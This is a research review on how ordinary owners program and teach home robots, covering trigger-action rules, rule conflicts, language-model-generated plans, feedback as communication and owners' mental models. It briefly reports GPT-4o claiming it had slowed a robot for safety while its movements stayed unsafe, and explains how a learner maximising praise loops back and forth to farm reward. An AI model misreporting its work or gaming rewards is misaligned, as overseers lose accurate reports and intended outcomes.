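Trigger-action rules are instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". People already use them to connect smart-home devices through services such as IFTTT (If This Then That). Much of the evidence about whether lay users can write rules therefore comes from studies of lights and blinds rather than robots.

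### Events, states and actions that need undoing

Suppose an owner wants the robot to work quietly while a baby sleeps, and writes "if the baby falls asleep, work quietly". Falling asleep is an event, which happens at one moment, while being asleep is a state, which lasts for a while. If the owner adds the rule during a nap, what happens depends on whether the rule responds to the event or the state, as the table shows.

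| Time | What happens | "When the baby falls asleep, work quietly" | "While the baby is asleep, work quietly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 pm | Owner adds the rule during a nap | **Normal noise** | Quiet |
| 2:30 pm | Baby wakes | Normal noise | Normal noise |
| 7:00 pm | Baby falls asleep | Quiet | Quiet |
| 7:00 am | Baby wakes | **Quiet** | Normal noise |

The event rule has no effect on the first nap, because the baby is already asleep, and it leaves the robot in quiet mode the next morning. The owner needs a second rule to switch quiet mode off.

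*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of action. An instantaneous action, such as sending a message, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes time but ends by itself. A sustained action, such as switching to quiet mode, lasts until something reverses it. In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a particular behaviour.

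### Can ordinary people write rules that work?

Blase Ur and colleagues asked people recruited online to write rules for given tasks (Brown University, 2014). One interface resembled IFTTT, and the other also allowed several triggers and actions in the same rule. Participants did fairly well with both, and those with no programming experience did as well as the others.

Owners also need to recognise when a rule is wrong. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes an online study in which 153 people read prewritten rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds made it harder for people to predict what a rule would do. An owner who rereads a faulty rule may therefore miss the fault.

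*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found that fixing a faulty rule is harder still. Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours correcting rules in a simulated smart home. The rules almost worked but had faults, such as opening the blinds at night. Ten people had to find and fix the faults without help. In four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten fixed the rules completely. Five succeeded in the other task, the easiest, which only required changing a time.

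The rules had the form "IF an event happens, WHILE a state holds, THEN do this". A tutorial explained the parts, but participants confused them in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions and failed in all 21. Some thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as it was dark. Others added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to make a rule also run at 10 pm, but the rule could then almost never run.

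In 14 sessions, participants chose devices that couldn't solve the problem. Several assumed that a motion detector could detect whether someone was in the room. The rule about the baby could fail in the same way, because a baby who lies still may be awake.

Programming experience helped only slightly, if at all. In one task, seven participants gave up because they were determined to use a loop, which the system didn't allow, and six of the seven had programmed before.

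Clearer wording may help, but the evidence is mixed. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found signs that "when" and "while" help people distinguish events from states, and that explaining how the system evaluates rules helps them spot rules that won't work. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, participants tended to prefer "when" for events, but "when" may not have helped them tell events from states any better than "if". A robot could rely less on these words by describing what a rule will make it do, such as "I'll work quietly until the baby wakes up".

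### Programming a robot on the spot

Many robot programming tools for lay users replace text with on-screen blocks that the user joins like jigsaw pieces. Rough and Quigley (2017), in *TAPping into Mental Models with Blocks*, explored blocks as a way to write trigger-action rules and still observed slips and mistakes. A block editor can stop the owner from leaving out the action, but not from picking "falls asleep" when they mean "is asleep".

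Other tools show the program in the place where the robot will work. PRogramAR uses augmented reality to simulate what the robot will do and immediately shows whether the robot can carry out a rule. Seventeen people aged 18 to 83 used the tool to program a robot to help them with three tasks.

Tabula, a tablet tool introduced in *Sketching Robot Programs On the Fly* (2023), combines speech with drawing. The owner says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a path on a floor plan to the garage and then the kitchen. The owner doesn't have to specify that the robot must pick up the groceries in the garage or that they belong in a kitchen cabinet, because the software infers both.

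*Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested Tabula with 21 people, 12 of whom had programmed before. After 26 minutes of tutorial videos, participants wrote programs for a robot to put away a toy, fetch groceries and direct party guests, plus one program of their own choice. No robot was in the room, so they had to judge each program from the list of steps on the tablet. They relied heavily on this list, and six wanted to redo or revise a program after reading it.

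Eleven participants would have preferred more freedom to combine speech and drawing, especially to give instructions one step at a time. They wanted to send the robot to the garage, tell it to take the groceries, and then send it to the kitchen. Tabula required them to speak the whole command first and then draw the whole route.

Participants were also divided about the steps the software filled in. Eleven commented favourably and 13 unfavourably, including four who did both. Of the seven who knew no programming language, only one liked the help. Eight people questioned whether the robot could or should know enough about the home to make these choices, and five wanted more control over exactly where the robot went. The software relies on a prior assumption when it puts the groceries in a cabinet the owner never mentioned, and the owner may want them left on the counter.

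Polaris, the system in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), lets users specify the result they want and uses planning software to choose and order the steps. However, a goal such as "all the mugs in the dishwasher" doesn't specify how the robot should carry them, so it leaves out most of the user's preferences.

### Two sensible rules that conflict

Suppose the owner's first rule is "if the laptop is open, carry drinks round the far side of the table". A month later, the owner adds "if a child is sitting on the far side, carry hot drinks along the near side". The robot is now bringing hot coffee.

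| Laptop | Child on the far side? | Laptop rule | Child rule | Permitted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Either |
| Open | No | Far side | Doesn't apply | Far side |
| Closed | Yes | Doesn't apply | Near side | Near side |
| Open | Yes | Far side | Near side | **None** |

Each rule is sensible, but together they rule out every route when the laptop is open and the child is on the far side. A robot that always follows the newest rule would protect the child here, but only because the owner happened to write that rule second. The owner could give the rule about the child priority, or add a third rule for the robot to leave the coffee on the kitchen counter.

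The owner may not notice the conflict by watching the robot. If the laptop is open on 30% of trips and the child is on the far side on 10%, and the two are unrelated, both happen on 3% of trips. An owner who watches ten trips then has a 74% chance of never seeing the problem.

People also misjudge how rules interact. In seven of Zhang and colleagues' unaided sessions, participants assumed nonexistent connections between rules, and all seven sessions failed. Some tried to stop a blind from opening at night by adding a rule that closed it at 10 pm. But the original rule still opened the blind whenever the brightness fell below a certain level, including after 10 pm.

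Software can look for such problems before the robot moves. With two yes-or-no conditions, as in the table, it has to check only four combinations. With ten, it has to check 1,024, which is easy for a computer but not for a person.

*Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to programs for robots that interact with people. Its tool, RoVer, represents a program as a network of situations the robot can be in and the steps between them, then searches for any path that breaks a social norm. It does this while the designer is working and describes each violation in plain English, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's project page. These checks helped nine application developers identify and understand violations, but developers know far more about programs than most owners do.

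Lay users may struggle to specify what the software should check. In an online survey of 447 people, participants wrote policies for a smart home and looked for undesirable patterns in rules. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote a suitable policy, but in others nobody did. Participants also didn't always mind the patterns that checking tools flag, so owners may learn to ignore the warnings.

AutoTap also uses the policies to write the rules. The user specifies a policy, for instance that the front door is never unlocked when nobody is home, and the software writes or repairs rules to satisfy it. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves. But if the owner's wishes conflict, as they do with the coffee, software can only find the conflict, and the owner still has to decide which wish matters more.

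### When software writes the program

Owners can now describe a task in ordinary words and have a language model write the program. They no longer need to learn how to write rules, but they still have to check that the program does what they meant.

Zhang and colleagues found that corrections written by software can help people, but not in every task. Their software used logical search, not a language model. Twenty participants chose from its corrections. Ten of them first marked the home's mistakes on a timeline. For the other ten, the software inferred the mistakes from times when they had manually reversed what a device did. Compared with a third group that worked unaided, the first group did significantly better in three of the five tasks, and the second in one.

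With this help, participants who confused IF and WHILE still fixed the rules in 26 of 43 sessions, whereas nobody who confused them without help succeeded. But participants misread something, such as taking "above" for "below", in 46 of the 100 assisted sessions, compared with one of the 50 unaided ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread rules they didn't write. The assisted groups also had more suggestions to read, which could explain part of the difference. In ten sessions, participants rejected every correct suggestion. One participant turned down a rule that would have kept the blind closed, because she thought its extra condition would make the blind open more often.

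In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a robot's program people need to see. Thirty-five people asked in their own words for a kitchen task, such as setting a table, and GPT-5.1 wrote a plan for two robot arms. Each person tried three versions of the interface, all of which included a simulation of the robot. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people step through the details and edit them.

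People felt more in control when they could edit the plan than when it was hidden, and they found the system more transparent. The version that showed only the main steps didn't differ significantly from the others on either rating. But the editable plan didn't significantly improve the robot's success, and participants rated its workload about a quarter higher than with only the main steps visible. An owner's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that they have found the plan's mistakes.

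Six participants also noticed that similar requests produced different plans. One was still confused about why the same instructions had worked in the first trial but failed in the next two. The robot could avoid this problem by saving a program once the owner has approved it, instead of writing a new one each time.

Some faults are hard to find by reading a program because they appear only in the robot's movements. In *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), 18 people programmed a robot arm by giving instructions to GPT-4o. For half of them, software checked the simulated movements for five problems, including collisions, excessive speed and gaps that could trap a hand. When the software warned of a problem, they could press a button to send the warning to GPT-4o, which then revised the program.

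| Task | Program quality with checks (out of 10) | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Sorting | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The differences were statistically significant for the first two tasks. Kim and colleagues calculated the scores from the same five checks, so the results show that people can use warnings to fix the problems the software looks for, but not that the programs were better in other ways.

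The language model was worse at catching problems in its own programs than the separate checks were. When Kim and colleagues gave it the same safety rules and asked it to review its programs, it wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety but still produced unsafe movements. Its programs averaged 6.3 across three tasks, compared with 7.7 with the separate checks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts when reviewing its own work but used all five attempts with the checks. A newer model would probably do better, but neither method reliably removed the gaps that could trap a hand.

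Participants didn't always pay attention to the warnings. One admitted to "being kind of lazy" and pressing the repair buttons without studying the changes. Another wasn't bothered by warnings about speed, assuming the robot would work behind a barrier, though few homes have one.

A program can pass all of these safety checks and still carry the coffee over the laptop. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a plan against the user's own wishes. GPT-4 turns a request into formal rules, and the system translates them back into plain language. The user then confirms or corrects the rules and sets how strict each one should be, and separate software tests the plan against them. In a study with 12 people, these features raised participants' ratings of plan quality and of their satisfaction with the system. The study covered everyday planning, not robots,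 and such ratings don't establish that people caught mistranslated rules. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some owners would approve a rule that meant the opposite of what they wanted.

### Where rules work better than examples

Rules are especially good for prohibitions. If an owner demonstrates ten chores without entering the study, the robot can't tell whether the study is off limits or the owner had no reason to go in. The rule "Never go into the study" removes that ambiguity. The participant in Patel and Chernova's research who didn't want the robot to touch their pet could also have conveyed this in one sentence.

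The same is true of exceptions and times. A robot learning from examples would need to see several weeks of behaviour to work out that the owner wants the dishwasher emptied every morning except Sunday, and even then it might attribute the gaps to something else. Rules can also state limits that people rarely reveal in a demonstration, such as keeping drinks at least 20 cm from the laptop. The owner needs to know the right number, but for positions this may be easier than writing a description. One participant in the SHRIMP study found it "much easier to input a value" than to describe where an object should go.

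Numbers are less helpful for force or style of movement. Few owners know how many newtons of force they want the robot to use when it wipes the table, and "gently" doesn't specify an amount. A graceful movement has no obvious number either. Owners can recognise these qualities when they compare two attempts, or show them by guiding the arm. Even a clearly worded preference may have little effect if the robot can't turn it into movement, as Li and colleagues found with π0.5.

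A strict rule also leaves no room for trade-offs. If the robot must stay 30 cm from the laptop, it will take a one-minute detour to avoid passing at 29 cm. With a reward function, the robot would weigh the extra centimetre against the extra minute, but the owner would have to teach it the weights. VeriPlan partly solves this by letting the owner mark a rule as a firm limit or a wish.

An owner can only write a rule for something they have thought of. *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households' Social Needs* (Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues, 2021) studied families who had six weeks to find uses for programmable devices. Even with extensive help, the families struggled to identify what they wanted to automate, apart from social needs. Owners may find it easier to write rules for a robot after it has done something they dislike, because they then have a specific complaint.

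## What do people believe the robot has learned?

However they teach, owners have to decide what to correct next and when to stop. They base these decisions on their mental model, which is their picture of what the robot knows, how it learns and what it will do next. An owner who thinks the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, when it has only memorised one path, will stop teaching too early, while one who thinks it has learned nothing will repeat a lesson it doesn't need. Since owners can't see the robot's weights, they have to judge from its behaviour and from what they would expect of a person or a pet.

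### Praise as a message

Suppose an owner says "good" each time the robot carries the mug a step closer to the desk, and "no" each time it steps back. The owner means "yes, that's the way". But in reinforcement learning, a common way of training robots, the software treats praise as points and searches for the behaviour that scores the most.

Suppose the trip takes four steps, "good" adds 1 point and "no" subtracts 0.5. Walking straight to the desk scores 4 points. If the robot steps back and forward again ten times on the way, it loses 5 points and gains another 10, for a total of 9. A robot that treats the feedback as points to maximize will therefore keep stepping back and forth, since its score rises the longer it delays delivering the coffee.

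Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how untrained people taught a simulated robot and questioned whether people's rewards fit what the algorithm expects. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, then tested directly whether people give rewards that a learner could exploit by walking in circles. Their participants taught cartoon dogs on a grid of nine squares to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave such exploitable rewards, judging by their own answers about which rewards would make up for which punishments.

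In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants taught software learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised their reward. Others used Bayes' rule to treat each reward or punishment as evidence of what the teacher wanted.

People easily taught the second kind to reach the house. They also taught the reward-maximisers to stay on the path, but often couldn't get them through the door, because these learners kept walking back and forth to collect praise. Simulated teachers succeeded with every learner by rewarding it only when it entered the house, but people didn't reduce their praise for the learners that exploited it.

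The meaning of praise also changes over time. When 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for a week of game days, their rewards for the same correct steps fell steadily, to around 0.4 on a scale that ran up to 1. They presumably felt the dog needed less encouragement, but a learner that took the rewards literally would conclude that the steps had become less desirable. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2008) found that spoken feedback also contradicts the assumption that the same behaviour always earns the same reward. The people in Hindemith and colleagues' study who became stricter with their stars once Pepper had caught the ball were doing something similar.

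People can still teach other people simple concepts by example almost as well as possible (*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, 2020). Teachers expect the learner to work out what they mean. A robot that uses the noisily rational model does this to some extent, because it treats a choice or a push as evidence of a preference. A robot with a thumbs-up button should treat a press of the button the same way.

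### What people want to tell a robot

A thumbs-up button also limits what people can say. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, studied what people would do without such limits. They showed 34 people, aged 19 to 65, six videos of simulated robots learning by trial and error. A cleaning robot had to collect dirt and leave the room without hitting the furniture, and a robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in its training. After each video, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better, giving 204 answers.

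The researchers sorted the answers into a framework called TOSS, named after four parts of a teaching decision:

| Part | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Behaviour that makes the person want to respond | The arm misses the box, or its aim improves |
| Objective | What the person wants to achieve | Slower movement, a finished subtask, knowledge of the room |
| Signal | How the person would convey it | Praise, advice, a demonstration, information, deliberate silence |
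| Strategy | The person's overall approach | Coach the robot, redesign it, simplify the task, leave it alone |

Participants judged the robot by how it compared with its earlier attempts as well as by how well it did the task. An owner might therefore praise a clumsy trip with the mug because it was better than yesterday's. If the robot treats the praise as approval of the route, it will learn to keep making clumsy trips.

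In many of the wishes, people also assumed that the robot could take in facts. One person wanted to "let the robot know where the dirt's and vase are". The cleaning robot learned by keeping a score for each move from each square, so it had nowhere to store such a fact. Hilpert and colleagues infer that people assume the robot has an internal model of the world. A robot with a language model might be able to use the information, but only if its designers have connected what it hears to how it moves.

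Silence is harder to interpret, and a robot that treats it as approval will sometimes be wrong. Some participants chose not to interfere because the robot was doing well, and others because they wanted it to explore by itself. The researchers suggest that teachers may also leave a robot alone because they have run out of ideas.

Participants never taught either robot, so the study shows what people think they would do. One researcher did most of the sorting, although senior colleagues reviewed it and 26 people checked the result in a workshop. The categories are a useful list of what owners may try to convey, but the study is too small to establish how common each one is.

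### When the robot seems to be learning

People who teach a robot look for signs that the teaching is working. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a four-point scale for how closely learning is tied to teaching. A robot may learn nothing from the interaction, learn once after it ends, learn at intervals during it, or learn continuously. Some robots combine several of these.

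Dallas and colleagues placed 20 published studies on the scale twice, first by when the robot actually learned and then by when the teacher would have thought it learned. They recruited no participants and took all 20 studies from the reference list of one review. Because there are only a few studies at each point on the scale, their conclusions are best treated as hypotheses.

In some studies, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze or scripted movements made it look attentive, and teachers responded by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing. In studies where the robot learned only after the session, teachers often gave redundant demonstrations, apparently because they couldn't tell what it still needed to learn.

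Even if a robot learns correctly, a delay before its behavior changes could lead its owner to repeat a correction. Suppose the robot updates its weights only overnight, and each time the owner pushes its arm away from a laptop, the weight on laptop distance will increase by 0.5. The owner pushes the arm at breakfast, sees no change at lunch, and pushes it five more times that day. Overnight the robot adds 3.0 to the weight, six times as much as the first push alone would have added. The robot could prevent this by telling the owner after the first push that the change will take effect the next day.

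### How the owner's picture goes wrong

An owner may assume that the robot has learned the reason for a lesson when it was given only an example. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) studied a simple version of this problem. In the study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like sudoku, played with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach, but the robot learned only from the tokens. Someone who wanted to teach "different shapes and colors", but showed two circles and a square in three colours, taught it only about colours.

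The same gap can arise when an owner demonstrates a route, as in Avaei and colleagues' example of the wall the robot doesn't know about. Richter and colleagues expected some confusion of this kind, so they attributed the feedback to a separate "supervisor" to keep participants from thinking the robot could read what they typed.

People can also expect the robot to generalize a lesson as another person would. Someone who has seen the robot keep coffee away from a phone may assume it will always do so, although it was only avoiding the laptop beside the phone. Owners who write "when the baby falls asleep" while the baby is already napping may expect the robot to go quiet at once. Better tools can help. In Moorman and colleagues' study, people with both augmented reality and a language model's advice predicted the robot's performance on new tasks more accurately than those with replay alone.

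Good behaviour can convince people that their teaching worked when it had no effect. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 37 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve whatever feedback it received. Every participant rated their own training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, with an average of 5.5. They judged the dog's ability accurately, with an average correlation of 0.95 between their ratings and its true ability, but wrongly credited their training for its improvement.

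An owner has even less to go on after a single success. The robot may take the detour around the laptop because it has learned the preference, or because a chair is blocking the direct route. But an owner who is satisfied quickly may still be right. In the Delft study, what the robot learned from one demonstration usually still applied when the researchers changed the scene.

When a robot fails to learn, people may wrongly blame its hardware. Richter and colleagues' participants tended to agree that the robot had "visual limitations", with average ratings from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5. But the robot was software that registered every token exactly, and it failed to learn because of which tokens were chosen. Some of Hilpert and colleagues' participants wanted to give the robots new sensors or a better hand, although the robots were still in training. An owner who suspects the camera may clean the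 lens when a different example would have solved the problem. People might also blame themselves for a robot's limitations, but Richter and colleagues' questionnaire didn't cover that.

### Telling people what a lesson taught

Richter and colleagues also tested a way to correct these mistakes. They divided participants equally into three groups, which differed in the feedback they received after each round. For the first group, a language model compared what each person had typed with what the robot had learned, and the feedback was positive only when the two matched. The second group was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and the third received no feedback.

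| Feedback after each round | Concepts taught | Agreement with "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot learned what the person intended | 81% | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73% | 2.24 |
| None | 68% | 2.28 |

The feedback about intentions led to better teaching than the simpler feedback, although the difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. One likely reason is that the feedback about intentions didn't reward people for teaching something by accident. An owner who tries to teach the robot to avoid the laptop but hears "I've learned to carry the mug higher" knows at once that the lesson went wrong.

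People taught better, but they did not feel they understood the robot any better. All three groups reported low understanding and high frustration. They had all watched the robot fill in the puzzle after every fifth round, so seeing its current result was not enough for them to understand how it learned.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot that asks its owner for comparisons gives clues about what it has learned, and some of them are misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away dishes. The robot has learned that its owner wants the plates stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them. The accompanying table shows three questions it could ask.

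| How the robot chooses the question | First option | Second option | What the owner is likely to think | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To gain information | Carries plates low and stacks them | Carries plates high and doesn't stack them | It's unsure about height and stacking | The preferred height |
| To reveal what it knows | Starts low, then goes high, and stacks | Starts high, then goes low, and stacks | It's unsure only about height | Nothing, because the average height is the same |
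| To do both | Stays low and stacks | Starts high, then comes down to stack | It's unsure only about height | The preferred height |

Habibian and colleagues' method assumes that people take whatever stays the same in both options as something the robot knows, and whatever varies as something it is unsure about. It then chooses the question with the highest total score:

score = information gain + λ × how strongly the question would lead the owner to the right belief

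The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it has learned when it chooses a question. As the robot becomes more certain, it has less information to gain, so its questions increasingly show what it knows.

In an online test, 50 people watched questions designed to be revealing and correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about. Ten people then answered questions from a real robot arm in person. The robot learned their preferences about as well from questions chosen to be both informative and revealing as from questions chosen only for information, and they found the combined questions easier to answer.

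The researchers then let another ten people decide when the robot was ready to work alone. The robot had usually learned how to stack the dishes after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but when questions were chosen only for information, they answered all 12 and never decided that the robot was ready.

In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. The combined questions led participants to notice this gap, while the purely informative ones left them unsure even about what the robot had learned.

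Each in-person study had only ten people, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference between six questions and twelve matters to an owner. Choosing questions by information gain reduces the number of answers the robot needs, but the owner benefits only if they realise that the robot has enough answers. The tests involved only two or three preferences at a time, so the method may work less well when a robot has many to reveal.

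### Replays, new situations and words

The robot can also show what it has learned by doing the task. After eight questions in Habibian and colleagues' first in-person study, the robot performed the behaviour it had learned, and participants judged whether it was what they wanted. A replay is easy to understand and will expose an obvious mistake, but it can't show which of several lessons the robot has learned.

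Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that the robot has learned to avoid the laptop and that it has only copied the demonstrated path. In the original layout, the robot would make the same trip either way, so watching it repeat the trip leaves the odds at 50–50. The owner then moves the laptop onto the old path. A robot that has learned the preference will go around the laptop, while one that copied the path might do so only one time in ten. If the robot goes around it, the probability that it has learned the preference rises to 91%.

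A user therefore learns more from a test in a new situation than from a replay, provided the robot would act differently there depending on which of the likely lessons it had learned. Moving the sugar bowl wouldn't reveal such a difference. The robot could choose the layout itself and show the trip in a simulation, which would also avoid spilling coffee on the keyboard if the lesson had failed.

A stated preference can cover many situations. If the robot says, "I keep drinks away from electronics," the owner learns that it has generalised from the laptop and can immediately object that the old phone in the drawer doesn't matter. But the owner doesn't learn how strongly the robot applies the preference. With the careful owner's weights from the first section, 30 centimetres of extra distance are worth 3 points, or six seconds. The robot could say, "I'll take up to six seconds longer to stay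 30 centimetres further from the laptop," which an owner can judge more easily than a weight of 0.1.

Owners may still misread a rule, as many of Zhang and colleagues' participants did, and the robot may not behave as its stated preference suggests. If the robot briefly stated the preference and then made a trip in a new layout, the owner could check both the preference and the movement.

Visual displays may work well for showing what a robot can do. In *Explainable OOHRI*, Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026) used augmented reality to mark objects with colours, menus and short explanations of the robot's limits. Participants developed accurate mental models of these limits. Preferences may be harder to show this way because they often involve trade-offs.

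### Asking the owner to predict the robot

A person can watch a replay and appear to understand it, but still be wrong about what the robot has learned. Asking them to predict what the robot will do in a new situation tests their understanding directly, and then showing them what it would do lets them correct any mistakes.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tries to improve on this method by borrowing from mathematics lessons, where students sometimes learn by correcting a wrong solution. Thirty-nine people aged 21 to 77 watched two simulated robots move around small grids. One delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could ride a skateboard to save energy. Narayan disguised the features, showing mud as plain yellow squares, so participants had to work out the penalties from the robots' behaviour.

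Between demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's route in a new layout. A second group also explained their predictions. The third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and corrected it. Everyone who made a mistake then saw their answer next to the right one. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people often made in earlier research. For example, people often noticed that the robot avoided mud but underestimated how strongly, so they expected it to cut through mud to save steps.

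Neither explaining nor correcting wrong routes produced a significant improvement, either immediately or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. None of the study's six hypotheses was supported. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the other group got slightly worse. But only 30 people returned for the second test, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the thesis's claim that the techniques improve retention is therefore weak.

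The study also can't show whether making predictions helps, because all three groups made them, but it does show that predictions can reveal specific misunderstandings. Participants did much better immediately after the lesson with the delivery robot than with the skateboard robot, whose trade-offs were more finely balanced. Owners may likewise understand that the robot avoids the laptop long before they can predict when it will pass near the laptop to take a shorter route.

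Narayan's participants studied robots that someone else had programmed. Owners who have taught a robot themselves may find it easier to predict what it will do, or they may predict what they meant to teach it. If an owner expects the robot to carry coffee around a phone and the robot plans to carry it over the phone, asking the owner to predict the robot's path is enough to reveal the difference.

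### Trust and understanding

Asking owners whether they understand the robot is a poor substitute for asking them to predict what it will do, because someone can feel they understand a robot without being able to predict it. In *Train your robot in AR*, by Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues, people wearing augmented-reality glasses taught a holographic robot in a virtual kitchen. After someone showed it how to heat milk in a microwave, the robot asked whether the microwave could also heat cola. It used graphics, text and speech to show what it had inferred, for instance that anything in the "bread" category could go in the toaster. People who felt they understood the robot better also tended to trust it more, but this doesn't establish that the explanations caused the trust.

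Schroder and colleagues' study gives clearer evidence that explanations can improve people's impressions more than their results. The editable plan made people feel more in control but did not significantly improve the robot's success. People can also do better without feeling more confident. In Richter and colleagues' study, the most successful group was no more confident than the others that it understood the robot. Lyu and colleagues did not find that people who gave less consistent comparisons were significantly less confident in them. Before carrying coffee past the laptop unsupervised, the robot would do better to show the owner a new layout and ask which way they expect it to go than to rely on how confident they feel.

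## What should the robot ask, and when?

Suppose an owner demonstrates the trip with the mug three times. The mug stays almost perfectly upright each time, but it passes the laptop at distances of 12, 40 and 23 cm. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether the owner doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it, but it can find out by asking.

### Finding the neglected feature

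Merker and colleagues developed a way for a robot to use this kind of variation to form a question. The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who are trying to control a feature usually keep it within a narrow range, so a wide range suggests they weren't trying to control it. But the robot can't compare centimetres with degrees directly, and some features vary more than others whatever people do. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who cared about different combinations of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator cared about it and when they didn't.

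The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which features the owner probably neglected. Suppose a spread as wide as 12 to 40 cm is eight times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who avoided it. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner neglected the laptop is now 8/9, or about 89%. With four features, there are 16 possible combinations of neglected ones, and the robot picks the most probable. A language model can first remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

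Next, the robot tells the owner that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt, and the robot shouldn't infer that spills don't matter. It therefore sets β high for laptop distance and low for the other features in the new demonstrations, and does the reverse in the original ones. The robot then learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations and about tilt mainly from the original ones.

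### Does it help to name the feature?

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The robot needed to learn about the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other. Participants gave three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward function improved.

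| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in learned reward | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| Carried the mug the way it had learned | −0.016 | 5 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 5 |

Extra demonstrations helped only when the robot had named the feature; otherwise, they made it worse. The improvement was small, on a scale where 1 is the whole gap between the best and worst trajectories in the test. It also depended on how the demonstrations were weighted. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations alike, the change from naming the feature was −0.017, no better than giving no guidance. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly because the robot then knows what the person was attending to.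 Otherwise, it would have to guess which demonstrations to trust about the laptop.

Participants changed what they attended to. When the robot asked about the laptop, the uprightness of the mug varied about twice as much between people as it did without guidance. After watching the robot's own attempt, they often emphasised the wrong feature. But naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, and some people liked having a concrete path to correct.

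The study made the task easier than it would be at home. Participants had moderate experience with robots, and the researchers told them all four goals in advance and reminded them before each condition. The robot also always named the right feature. If it had asked about the laptop when the participant had neglected the person at the table, it would have weighted the wrong parts of the demonstrations more heavily.

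Even the right question can be unclear. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they otherwise would have. Others kept as far away as they could. Both responses were reasonable, but they taught the robot opposite things. Asking "How close can I come?" would have shown that the robot needed the limit.

### Which kind of question?

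*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. In a label question, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did it correctly. In a demonstration question, the robot moves to a chosen starting position and asks the person to continue from there. In a feature question, the robot asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

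Cakmak and Thomaz studied what people ask when they are the learners by showing 12 people videos of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain way. Participants asked an average of 41 questions each. Feature questions made up 82% of these, label questions 14% and demonstration questions 4%. Most of the questions could be answered with yes or no. People often asked whether a feature mattered, had to have a certain value or could have a different one, but rarely asked what values it could have. They also pointed at objects or acted out what they meant, especially when learning movements.

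Another 18 people then taught a humanoid robot, Simon, to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill. The table gives equivalent questions about the mug, along with the results.

| Kind of question | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
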